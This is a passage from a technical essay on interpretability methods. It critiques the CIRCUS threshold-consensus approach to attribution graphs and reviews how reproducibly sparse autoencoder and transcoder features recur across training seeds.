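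Changing the strictest setting directly changes the consensus. When Parekh replaced the three settings with (0.65, 0.94), (0.82, 0.97) and (0.92, 0.995), the consensus grew from 625 edges to 887. When he dropped (0.6, 0.95) from the original three, it grew to 6,917. The paper's abstract claims that consensus graphs are about 40 times smaller than the union. That figure also comes from the original three settings (25,478 / 625 ≈ 41), and it compares the loosest of three ordinary graphs with the strictest. The revised version repeats the claim.

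The three graphs differ in size, but each larger graph contains every edge of the smaller ones. The first version took their low overlap as a sign that they disagreed. It measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two graphs share divided by the number that appear in either, and reported values from 0.025 to 0.27, with a mean of 0.13. When one graph contains another, this index equals the smaller size divided by the larger, so the two ends of the range are 625 / 25,478 and 6,917 / 25,478. Dividing the shared edges by the size of the smaller graph would have given 1 for every pair and shown that the graphs were nested.

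In the same run, the first version of the tiers classed 6,214 edges as contingent because they were influential despite low agreement. Together they carried 45% of the influence of all edges in the union. Of these edges, 2,497 survived only one of the three settings, so they score 1/3. The revised tiers use the stability score alone and would reject those 2,497 as noise, even though an influential edge can score low when most of the settings are strict.

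CIRCUS has an optional second round for cases where the core retains too little influence. It sets the core edges to zero and adds the edges that hold most of the remaining influence. In the nested run, this raised the retained influence from 0.78 to 0.96, but the resulting graph had 36,350 edges, more than the union. A trimmed version retained 0.91 with 9,546 edges, still far too many for a person to read.

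### Crossing the thresholds

The revised version avoids nested graphs by pairing a strict node threshold with a loose edge threshold, and a loose node threshold with a strict edge threshold. The setting (0.6, 0.99) keeps few nodes but most of the edges among them, while (0.9, 0.95) keeps many nodes but prunes the edges among them more heavily. An edge to a minor node may survive only under (0.9, 0.95), and a weak edge between two major nodes may survive only under (0.6, 0.99). The edges common to both graphs may therefore not match either one.

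Parekh tested this on short factual completions, such as capitals, arithmetic and trivia, using 50 prompts with Gemma-2-2B and 20 with Llama-3.2-1B, another small open model. He compared each consensus with two baselines of the same size, one made up of the most influential edges in the union and the other a random draw from it, with results averaged over ten draws. The consensus "wins" when it retains more influence than the baseline.

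| Model and settings | Mean influence retained | Wins against influence ranking | Wins against random edges | Consensus equals one single setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 3 nested | 0.817 | 50 of 50 | 37 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Gemma, 5 crossed | 0.822 | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Gemma, 9 crossed | 0.808 | 47 of 50 | 37 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Llama, 3 nested | 0.886 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
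| Llama, 5 crossed | 0.883 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Llama, 9 crossed | 0.892 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The last column shows that crossing usually produces a graph that no single setting gives, but the win rates do not show that this graph is better. The nested rows come from the strictest single setting, with no real consensus, and their win rates against both baselines are at least as high as those of the nine crossed settings. An analyst therefore doesn't need crossing to get these win rates.

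With nine crossed settings, the mean Jaccard index between pairs of graphs is 0.33 for Gemma and 0.35 for Llama. These values are better evidence of disagreement than the 0.13 from the nested run, even though they are higher. Part of the disagreement may still reflect graph size, because the Jaccard index of two graphs can't exceed the ratio of the smaller to the larger. If one graph has 1,000 edges and the other has 3,000, the index can be at most 0.33, which it reaches when the larger graph contains every edge of the smaller.

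Crossing node thresholds with edge thresholds also leaves the node sets nested. Each node enters at a single node threshold, whatever the edge threshold, so every node in the strict consensus must pass the lowest node threshold in the family. A Texas feature that enters at 0.888 can't have a core edge in any family that includes a node threshold of 0.6. The lowest node threshold alone may therefore determine whether the analysis finds that the model goes through Texas, however many other settings the analyst adds.

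### Two versions of influence retained

The table of wins depends on influence retained, which the paper's two versions treat differently. The revised version defines Φ as the sum of absolute edge weights. In the first version, Parekh deletes an edge, recomputes the graph's influence and reports the drop in total influence, Φ. If Φ were a plain sum, it would fall by exactly the deleted edge's absolute weight, and he would not need to recompute it. The first version's Φ is therefore closer to a measure of flow, in which an edge's value depends on what else is in the graph.

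The reported numbers fit the flow reading better. In the revised version's summary table, the core has an influence retained of 0.78 and the contingent edges carry 45% of total influence. The two groups don't overlap, so if these were shares of one sum, they would add up to 123%. The first version gives the core's share of the union's influence as 47%, which is compatible with the 45% but doesn't match the 0.78.

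The random baseline supports the same conclusion. If the consensus is around 40 times smaller than the union, a random draw of that size should hold about one fortieth of the union's weight. Under a plain sum, it should almost never beat a set that retains 0.81. But in the table, random edges win or tie on 13 of Gemma's 50 prompts with nine settings and on 30 with five. The crossed graphs may differ in size from those in the nested run, but the consensus would have to include most of the union to make these results plausible.

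The wins are weak evidence until the formula and the numbers match. They also come from comparing sets of edges with the full graph, not with the model.

CIRCUS also measures what it calls faithfulness, by comparing how a subgraph and the full graph divide their influence among the candidate output words. Again, the comparison is with the full attribution graph and not with the model. Over 20 prompts, the divergence averages 0.0010 for the consensus and 0.40 for the influence-ranked edges, hence the claim of a 400-fold improvement. The second figure has a standard deviation of 1.74, so a few prompts where the ranking did very badly produce most of that ratio. A more useful summary is that the consensus had the lower divergence on 17 of the 20 prompts.

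### Are stable edges just influential edges?

Both cuts rank by influence, so an edge that survives every setting must score high in all of them. Stable edges are therefore influential partly by construction. In the 25-setting grid, edges that survive every setting have about 70 times the mean influence of edges that survive only one. That is roughly what one would expect from the procedure, so it isn't independent support for the stable edges.

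Among the influential edges, the stability score is a rather coarse guide to an edge's importance in the graph. Parekh deleted edges one at a time, measured how far total influence fell, and found a rank correlation of 0.29 between that drop and stability. The mean drop rose from about 0.000006 for edges kept by two of the three settings to 0.00011 for edges kept by all three. He attributes the modest correlation to there being only three possible scores, which is probably part of the reason. He deleted the edges only in the graph, so the test doesn't show how stability relates to their effect in the model itself.

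One way to test whether combining settings is worthwhile is to compare the consensus with the best single setting for each prompt, picked after seeing the results. The single setting beats the consensus on 44 of the 50 Gemma prompts and 14 of the 20 Llama prompts. "Best" here means retaining the most influence, which an analyst can calculate for all nine graphs without knowing the true mechanism. Parekh objects that nobody could pick this setting without knowing the right answer for each prompt, but that would be a fair objection only if "best" meant closest to the model's mechanism. Still, the consensus stays within 0.02 of the best setting on this measure, so it may be a reasonable default for someone who doesn't want to defend one threshold.

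Varying the thresholds also leaves the ranking rule fixed. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) compares several rules for choosing features from cross-layer transcoders on the same two models. Three of the rules perform differently when they keep only a few features, but similarly when they keep about 400 or more. The nested core in CIRCUS has 61 nodes, well within the range where the rule matters, so its edges could be stable under every threshold and still depend on how the algorithm measures influence.

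A fourth rule in that comparison ranks each feature by the effect of removing it alone. Most features score zero because other features make up for the loss. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma and 255 in Llama had any effect, so the rule ordered the rest at random. A threshold sweep that used single-feature ablation instead of influence would therefore have almost no basis for ranking features beyond the first couple of hundred.

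### The patching test

Parekh checked the consensus against the model using activation patching, which copies internal values from one run into another and measures the change in the output. On 20 prompts, mean recovery (the gain in the relevant answer's logit) was 19.4 for consensus nodes, 6.8 for an equal number of random nodes, and 1.6 for nodes matched on influence. These are the strongest results in the paper, but its two versions attribute them to different experiments.

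In the first version, Parekh sets randomly chosen parts of the residual stream to zero, restores the original values at places identified by the consensus, and measures how much of the correct answer's logit returns. In the revised version, he copies the activations of consensus nodes from a prompt with a different answer and measures the shift towards that answer. The three means are the same in both versions to one decimal place. The ceiling, which Parekh calls the oracle, is 22.2 in the first version and 34.2 in the revised one, so the same mean of 19.4 is 87% of the ceiling in the first and 57% in the second. The p-value is 0.0004 in both, but it comes from a sign test in the first version and a Wilcoxon test in the revised one. A sign test gives exactly this value for 18 successes in 20, which was the first version's count against random nodes.

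So the numbers most likely come from the first experiment. The first version also contains a test closer to the revised description, which replaces half of the residual stream's entries with values from another prompt. In that test, the means were 7.3 for the consensus, 3.5 for random nodes and 0.4 for matched nodes, but the consensus scored higher on only 12 and 13 of the 20 prompts, which is not significantly different from chance in a sign test.

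Even the stronger result provides little evidence about edges. The first experiment restores the whole residual stream at a given layer and position, including everything there unrelated to the consensus feature. It tests whether the consensus identifies important layers and positions, so a graph that gets those right could pass even if its edges are wrong.

The matched control is also puzzling, because nodes matched on influence should do better than random ones but do worse. Close matches may not have been available, since the consensus draws its nodes from the top of the influence ranking and most of the remaining nodes must have less influence. In a separate test that removed nodes instead of restoring them, the consensus barely beat random nodes: the answer's logit fell by 22.2 for the consensus, 20.1 for random nodes and 16.1 for matched ones.

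### What stability selection guarantees

The idea behind CIRCUS, keeping what survives repeated selection, comes from statistics, where it can come with a proven limit on errors. In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) start from the common problem of finding which of thousands of candidate variables, such as genes, affect an outcome. Methods such as the Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, select a subset whose size depends on a tuning parameter λ that is hard to choose.

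Their procedure draws many random halves of the data and runs the selection on each. For every value of λ, it records how often each variable is selected. It keeps a variable if, for at least one λ, this frequency reaches a cut-off π. If p is the number of candidates and q is the average number that a random half selects across all values of λ, then the expected number of falsely selected variables V satisfies

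E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) p)

With 4,088 genes, a cut-off of 0.9 and q of about 57, the expected number of false selections is at most 1.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on data where they knew the answer. In data on vitamin production by a bacterium, they shuffled the values of all but six of the 4,088 genes, so that the shuffled genes could have no real relation to vitamin production. An ordinary Lasso with λ chosen by cross-validation selected 14 shuffled genes. When they added random variation to the Lasso's penalties and counted selection frequencies, all six intact genes were selected before any shuffled one. They also estimated a network of 160 genes and then shuffled the values of every gene, so that the true network had no edges. Stability selection then returned few edges or none.

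The bound assumes that the irrelevant variables are exchangeable, meaning that the selection treats them all alike statistically, and that the selection does no worse than random guessing. Parekh says his scores carry no such guarantee, because his settings are fixed in advance and not exchangeable. The methods also differ more fundamentally in where their frequencies come from. Stability selection computes them over random samples of the data and aims to make the choice of the tuning parameter λ matter less. CIRCUS uses one prompt and one graph, with no randomness, and computes its frequencies over different settings of the tuning parameters.

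CIRCUS takes its term for stability from a statistical procedure that keeps an edge if its selection frequency across resamples reaches a cut-off at any setting. CIRCUS doesn't resample, so at each setting an edge's frequency is either 1 or 0. The statistical rule would therefore return the union of the edges kept at each setting, whereas CIRCUS keeps only the edges that survive at every setting.

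Later work relaxes the assumptions but still needs random samples. Shah and Samworth's *Variable selection with error control* (2011) bounds the number of selected variables that had a low probability of being selected, and *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022) notes that these bounds require neither assumption. Bolasso is closer to the strict consensus because it keeps only the variables selected in every one of many resampled datasets, as the 2022 paper explains. An irrelevant variable would have to be selected by chance in all of those datasets, whereas CIRCUS prunes the same graph each time, so a false edge with a large weight always passes.

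A false selection also has no clear equivalent in pruning. An irrelevant gene has a true coefficient of zero, but an edge that pruning removes generally has a small, real effect in the local replacement model. "Noise" in the CIRCUS tiers means that an edge was weak under the chosen settings. Adding one very strict setting would lower many scores from 1 to 0.9 without any new information about the model, so the paper's analogy with a probability can mislead.

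### Paths with stable edges

An explanation such as "Dallas → Texas → say Austin → Austin" needs all three edges at once, and scores for individual edges don't show whether the edges occur together. Meinshausen and Bühlmann note that one can count how often all the members of a set are selected, or how often at least one is. The first count is the relevant one for a path. Suppose each of the three edges survives eight settings out of nine. The whole path survives eight settings if all three edges fail under the same one, but only six if each edge fails under a different one. A path of five such edges could survive as few as four settings, which would make it noise by the CIRCUS cut-off although every edge scores 0.89.

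Crossing the thresholds, so that the node threshold rises as the edge threshold falls, makes it more likely that edges in the same path are pruned under different settings. Suppose the node and edge thresholds are (0.6, 0.99), (0.8, 0.98) and (0.9, 0.95). An edge into a node that enters at 0.7 is pruned under the first setting, while a weak edge between two strong nodes may be pruned only under the third. If so, each edge scores 2/3 and counts as contingent, but a path that needs both is complete only under (0.8, 0.98) and scores 1/3. Under nested settings, weak edges are pruned together at the strict end, so a path scores the same as its lowest-scoring edge.

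If only the node cut is applied, a path opens at exactly the highest entry threshold among its nodes. In the invented graph with an early "Dallas" feature, "Dallas" enters at 0.694, "capital" at 0.816 and the first Texas feature at 0.908. Between 0.694 and 0.908, the graph contains "Dallas" but no route from it to the answer. An analyst could therefore correctly report that the Dallas feature and "say Austin" are both very stable and still have no path connecting them.

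Some programs also remove the parts of a graph that pruning has disconnected, so losing one edge near the output can remove a whole branch. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) builds attribution graphs from a model's hidden states and discards every node and edge that pruning has cut off from the target output. *SCAN* (2026), a method for editing facts stored in a model, prunes edges and then removes any node that no longer feeds another node.

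Discarding disconnected parts before counting edges loses more of the graph but makes the stability score a better measure. An edge then counts only when it still has a route to the output, so the stability of "Dallas → Texas" also depends on what is downstream of it. Without this step, the edge can score well even in settings where it has no route to the output.

Counting complete paths would be too strict if several features share a role. When either of two Texas features can carry the step, the analyst should count the settings in which at least one unbroken path runs from Dallas to Austin through either feature. For the node cut, this count depends on the first route to become complete, at 0.908 in the example, and the second Texas feature can be missing from the graph without affecting the claim.

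## Which features return when a transcoder is retrained

All the graphs in a threshold sweep come from one transcoder checkpoint. If a second checkpoint has no Texas feature, its graphs have no path through Texas to count at any threshold. How much this matters depends on how often features in general fail to return. Most evidence on this comes from sparse autoencoders, which researchers have retrained and compared much more often than transcoders.

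### Why two runs disagree

Two checkpoints can differ in seed (which sets the random starting weights), data order, training length, sparsity and the size of their dictionary (the set of features). They can also differ in activation function, which affects how training keeps features sparse. A ReLU dictionary keeps every positive activation, and the training objective penalizes their sum (an L1 penalty). TopK keeps the k largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. JumpReLU, which Ameisen and colleagues use in their cross-layer transcoder, gives each feature its own learned cut-off.

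The seed matters because the objective rewards only accurate reconstruction and sparsity, and many different dictionaries do about equally well on both. Shi and colleagues work through a small example, restated here with Texas. Suppose the model represents "US state" and "Texas" as two perpendicular directions, and "Texas" never occurs without "US state". One dictionary could have a state feature that is active on every state and a Texas feature that adds the Texas direction. In another, the state feature could be inactive on Texas while the Texas feature writes both directions. More generally, if the Texas feature takes over a fraction δ of the state signal, the state and Texas features have activations 1 − δ and 1 on the word "Texas", and the reconstruction is perfect for every δ from 0 to 1.

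The L1 penalty on that word is 2 − δ, so training with it favours δ = 1. TopK has no such penalty, so if it allows two active features, every δ gives the same loss and the random initialization can determine which one training reaches. Real dictionaries are much messier, but such ties may be one reason TopK features depend more on the seed than ReLU features do.

### How researchers match features

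The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so feature 500 in one run has no particular relation to feature 500 in another. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) pair features from two runs by the direction of their vectors. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output. Paulo and Belrose compute the cosine similarity between vectors from the two runs (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones). They then use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity, once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. A feature counts as shared if it gets the same partner both times and both similarities are at least 0.7.

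The share of features that "return" depends on that cut-off. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so few pairs reach 0.7 by chance, but two directions 46 degrees apart are still far from identical. When Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, raised the cut-off, every type of autoencoder they tested had fewer stable features, but the ranking of the types stayed the same. Comparisons between methods are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

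The pairing rule seems to matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues matched each feature to its nearest neighbour, even when several features shared the same one, and got nearly the same set of matches as with one-to-one pairing. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) ranked the training methods in the same order whether it paired features by direction or by how strongly they responded to 50,000 images.

However, a cosine of 0.7 is too low to show that two features have the same effect. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) studied vision encoders, networks that turn images into vectors. Li removed a feature, separately removed its match from another run, and compared the two changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending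 on the encoder, layer and dictionary size.

Li also gives a formula for the same kind of error at the layer where the features act:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine of the two decoder vectors, ρ is the similarity of the features' activations across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall activation sizes. When c is 0.7, the lowest possible error is 0.51 (at ρ = 1 and r = 0.7), about twice the limit of 0.25. Only pairs with c of at least 0.87 can get below the limit. Later layers might ignore some of the difference, but in Li's tests this check at the layer, which takes little compute, correctly predicted the result at the output for nearly 99% of pairs or more.

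### How many features return

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders on the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. The two runs shared 42% of their features. Autoencoders with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

Training with more seeds recovers some of the missing features, but slowly. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of a run's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight runs. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced it. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty shared more features across seeds than TopK autoencoders did.

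Gerasimov and colleagues estimated how likely each feature was to return. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each and k = 64, again changing only the starting weights. For each feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 autoencoders contained a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature's own. On average, a feature returned in about 75% of the runs. About 52% of features were "stable", returning in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were "unstable", returning in at most 5%.

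The 75% and 30% results conflict less than they seem to, because Gerasimov and colleagues used a smaller dictionary on a smaller model and required only the decoder vectors to match. Both studies also kept the data order fixed, so neither tests retraining from scratch on reshuffled data.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that deleting random stable features from the reconstruction did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions than deleting four times as many unstable ones. They deleted more unstable features because those are active less often. The unstable features also tended to respond to spelling. Automatically written descriptions used the word "substring" for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones, and "phrase" for 4% of unstable features and 32% of stable ones.

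### Subspaces that recur

Individual unstable features rarely return, but the subspace of activation space they occupy may. A subspace contains every point that can be reached by combining a set of directions, as a plane does in three-dimensional space. Many different pairs of directions span the same plane, so two runs can learn features that span the same subspace but don't match.

Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data to test whether this could make features unstable. Of 100 true features in 32 dimensions, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the 80 almost every time, but features for the other 20 returned only about a quarter of the time.

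In GPT-2 itself, the main directions of one run's unstable features also accounted well for the unstable features of other runs. This is weaker evidence than the artificial case because the subspace is large. The unstable features had an effective dimension of 59% to 65% of the whole space, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions captures, on average, 60% of a vector's squared length, so some agreement would arise by chance. A classifier that learned to recognise unstable features from their decoder vectors in one run also did almost as well on another, which is harder to attribute to chance.

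In autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share of features fell sharply, so the stability in the trained model reflects something about that model. Automatic descriptions of the random model's features could still score highly, so a convincing label would not have revealed that the model had learned nothing.

### When a graph node fails to return

If an analyst retrains the transcoder and the Texas feature has no match, that is little evidence against the claim that the model uses Texas. By Paulo and Belrose's figures, around 70% of the features in a large dictionary have no counterpart when the seed changes. Even a feature that is easy to describe may not return. One feature in their study responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its description predicted where it was active with a score of 0.865, but its closest match in the other run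 had a similarity of only 0.10.

Gerasimov and colleagues' results suggest testing whether the second checkpoint carries the Texas signal in several features, none of them close to the original. Li describes two ways to look for such a group. One adds features from the second run one at a time, up to eight, each time choosing the one that best reproduces the lost feature's contribution. The other fits a weighted sum of all the features from that run. If a group is found for the Dallas prompt, the analyst can keep the Texas step and redraw the supernode. If not, the signal may be in the second checkpoint's error nodes.

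The missing node may still be important even though unstable features have little effect on average. Pruning kept it for its influence on the single prompt that the graph describes. In the acronym prompts, for example, the answer depends on the first letters of words. Features for letter patterns are common among the unstable ones, so the features that matter most for an acronym could be among the least likely to return.

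### From autoencoders to transcoders

An autoencoder feature mostly writes back the direction it reads, so its encoder and decoder vectors are usually similar. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) excludes features whose two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.1 or less, treating them as failures of training. A transcoder feature reads an MLP's input and writes part of its output, so its two vectors need not be similar. Two transcoder features could both promote "Austin" but respond to different inputs, and comparing only their decoder vectors would count them as the same.

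Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained pairs of per-layer TopK transcoders that differed only in seed on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They required cosine similarities above 0.7 for both encoder and decoder vectors to match a feature across seeds.

| Features in each transcoder | Shared features | Share of dictionary | Share of feature activity | Shared features that match a neuron |
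|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 30% | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 25% | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 22% | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 20% | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 14% | 48% |

The last column shows how many of the returning features are close copies of a single neuron in the original MLP. These neurons are the same whatever the transcoder's seed, so two runs can both learn copies of them. Many of the other features had hardly been trained. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 features, the encoder vectors of features that matched no neuron had a median cosine of 0.48 with their random starting values. Some of the seed dependence therefore comes from the random start rather than from two runs reaching different good solutions.

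This applies less clearly to JumpReLU. Shabalin and Piotrowski saved the starting weights for only one JumpReLU run, and most of the features in use in that run had moved well away from their starting weights. They also report that a substantial number of JumpReLU features recur across seeds without matching a neuron.

Neuron-like features make up at least 40% of graph nodes in the last third of the layers for all but one of the transcoders in the study, but at most a third in the early layers. In a Dallas graph, a "say Austin" feature near the output may therefore be more likely to return after retraining than a feature on the word "Dallas" in the first layers.

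No published study appears to have matched the features of cross-layer transcoders across seeds. These features could well be less stable than those of per-layer transcoders. The training objective constrains what all the features together write to each MLP output, but not which earlier layer a feature reads from, so two runs have another way to reach similar scores with different features. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found, in two open cross-layer transcoders, that the more a feature writes to later layers, the less it resembles a neuron. If neuron-like features are the ones that return, cross-layer features may be less likely to do so, but this inference relies on evidence from a different kind of transcoder.

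The autoencoder results give reason to expect that many nodes will have no close match after retraining, but their percentages can't be applied to transcoders. Nobody yet knows what fraction of the features in a Haiku graph would return if the transcoder were retrained with a new seed.

### Larger dictionaries and narrower features

The shared fraction also falls with dictionary size across studies of autoencoders. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained a dictionary of 15 features and found nearly all of them again. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared three much larger dictionary sizes.

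| Features in dictionary | Share that returns | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 93% | *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* |
| 512 | 92% | *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* |
| 3,072 | 94% | reported by Shi and colleagues |
| 4,096 | 87% | *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* |
| 16,384 | 75% on average | Gerasimov and colleagues |
| 32,768 | 54% | *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* |
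| 32,768 | 42% | Paulo and Belrose |
| 131,000 | 30% | Paulo and Belrose |

These studies used different models, sparsity levels and matching rules, so the table shows only a rough trend. The number of returning features still rises with dictionary size. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, it grows from 470 in the smallest dictionary to 17,856 in the largest. Larger dictionaries also contain many more features that don't return.

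Part of the explanation is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. The narrower features may correspond to real distinctions in the model, but the objective can reward splitting even when there are none. Shi and colleagues describe artificial data with exactly two true features, on which a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features scored better than the best dictionary of two. Another random set of 1,000 features would presumably have scored about as well.

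In Ameisen and colleagues' "during" test, no feature was active on all twelve prompts, which shows splitting in a cross-layer transcoder. The idea of saying "during" has no fixed division, so two training runs might split it differently. One might have separate features for wars, meals and seasons, while another might divide the same cases by sentence structure. The decoder vectors in both runs would all promote "during" and could match well, but the encoder vectors would not match, so under a strict comparison all of these features would count as having disappeared.

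The test needs only one checkpoint and a set of prompts with the same answer, so an analyst can run it before training a second transcoder. For the Dallas graph, the analyst would collect varied prompts that the model completes with "Austin" and check whether any "say Austin" feature is active on all of them. If none is, the role is split among several features, and the analyst should look for a group of features in any other checkpoint.

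### Training more reproducible dictionaries

Two dictionaries can agree because their training began from the same starting point. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports that when autoencoders were retrained with a new seed and data order, 84% of features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the feature at the same position in the list. The order of features is arbitrary, so independent random starts would almost never produce this result, and both runs probably began from a common dictionary. Shi and colleagues report that the reputed stability of archetypal autoencoders, which tie features to examples in the training data, came from a shared starting point, and that the advantage disappeared when the runs started independently.

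Changing the activation function has a more reliable effect. These are some of Gerasimov and colleagues' results for GPT-2:

| Type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 72% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 50% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60% |

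ReLU with an L1 penalty almost eliminates unstable features but reconstructs the activations less accurately. HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work at several sparsity levels, is a compromise between stability and accuracy. JumpReLU explains as much variance as the larger TopK setting with a third as many unstable features, but has slightly more active features per token. This is mildly encouraging for cross-layer transcoders that use JumpReLU. More training helps only up to a point. With TopK, about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

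Which features return also depends on the training target. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained some autoencoders only to preserve GPT-2's final output. These learned quite different features across seeds, probably because many different internal computations can produce the same output. When the researchers also required activations in later layers to match the original model's, the features became similar across seeds.

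Gerasimov and colleagues also built a dictionary from several runs. They pooled the features, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that returned most often and briefly trained the result. This dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary TopK dictionary and contained far fewer unstable features. But during the final training some features drifted towards directions that return less often, so those directions seem useful for reconstruction.

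Shabalin and Piotrowski tried initializing a transcoder's encoder vectors to the directions of the model's own neurons. In a dictionary of 256,000 features, the fraction of encoder vectors with a cosine above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss faster. Two runs that start this way should agree more, though partly because they start alike. Pooling would avoid that objection but requires several full training runs, which would take a lot of compute for a transcoder with 30 million features. Pooling would also have to compare encoder vectors as well as decoder vectors, or it would merge features that write the same output but activate on different inputs.

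## Comparing graphs built with different transcoders

All graphs in a threshold sweep use the same list of features, so their shared edges can be counted. Two different transcoders have separate lists with unrelated numbering, so an edge such as "feature 812 to feature 4,077" in one graph doesn't correspond to any particular edge in the other. Defining edge overlap requires matching nodes in one graph to nodes in the other, and there are several reasonable ways to do this.

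### Levels of comparison

| Level | What the graphs must share to agree | What the comparison ignores | Where judgement enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched features | the same features, joined by the same edges | features that split or merge | the similarity cut-off, and whether it applies to encoder vectors, decoder vectors or both |
| Supernodes | groups with the same role and similar influence | the individual features | which features belong to a group, and its label |
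| Paths between supernodes | the same steps in the same order | how many features or layers a step takes | when to merge repeated steps, and how weak a path can be |
| Predicted effects of interventions | the same forecast for the output | the route inside the model | what to change, how strongly and in which layers |

Matching single features limits the overlap to a low value, because an edge can recur only if both its ends have matches. If 30% of nodes match, as in Paulo and Belrose's larger autoencoders, and matches are independent, only 9% of edges have two matched ends. Even if all of those edges recurred, the Jaccard index of two equally large graphs would be 0.09 / 1.91, or about 0.05. The nodes in a pruned graph may match more often than the average feature, but a low score at this level is still weak evidence against an explanation.

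Supernodes avoid most of this problem. For the edge from group S to group T, Ameisen and colleagues use

edge(S→T) = Σₜ f(t) · (Σₛ A[t, s]) / Σₜ f(t)

where t runs over the members of T, s runs over the members of S, and f(t) is the fraction of t's input that comes from outside T. The formula adds up the sources and averages over the targets. In the invented Dallas graphs, two Texas features that each supply 0.3 of the input to "say Austin" give the same group edge, 0.6, as a single Texas feature that supplies 0.6. Splitting "say Austin" into two features with the same inputs wouldn't change the result either.

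This works across transcoders only if the weights in A are shares of input. Doubling a feature's encoder vector and cut-off while halving its decoder vectors leaves the transcoder's output unchanged but doubles the raw weight of every edge into that feature. A raw weight of 2 in one graph and 4 in another could therefore describe the same connection.

To compare paths, an analyst can use the share of backward walks from "Austin" that pass through the Texas group, which is 0.36 in both invented graphs. This share doesn't depend on the number of features in the group, but it can change with the person who chose them. Someone who has already seen Texas in one graph will look for it in the next, so it is safer to group the features of each graph without seeing the other.

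Predictions about the output can be compared without matching features, since the model's output words are the same whichever transcoder is used. However, switching off "Texas" subtracts a different vector in each transcoder, so two graphs might disagree only because they predict the effects of slightly different changes. An analyst can avoid this by defining the change in terms of the model's activations rather than a transcoder's features, for example as removing one fixed direction from the residual stream at a given layer and token, and then working out what each graph predicts.

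Coarser comparisons tend to show more agreement, partly because they detect fewer differences. *CircuitSteer* (2026) found circuits in Gemma-2-2B from two random draws of example texts, using the same dictionary each time. For a sycophancy circuit, the edges had a Jaccard index of 0.58, but the steering vectors built from the circuits (directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour) had a cosine similarity of 0.97. Each steering vector averages the decoder vectors of many features, so it hardly depends on which edges are in the circuit. Their close agreement is reassuring for someone who wants to steer the model, but it is weak evidence that the edges are right.

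### Cross-layer and per-layer graphs

Ameisen and colleagues made graphs of the same prompts with a CLT and with PLTs, each with 10 million features in total, on their 18-layer model. They give these figures for two of the prompts:

| Measure | Prompt | CLT | PLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness | "Examiner interviews are available via" | 0.80 | 0.78 |
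| Replacement score | "Examiner interviews are available via" | 0.61 | 0.37 |

Path length is the average number of edges between a prompt token and the output, with paths weighted by their influence. The average leaves out paths that start at an error node. Long paths are more likely to include an error node, so the actual difference between the two designs is probably somewhat larger than the difference between 2.3 and 3.7.

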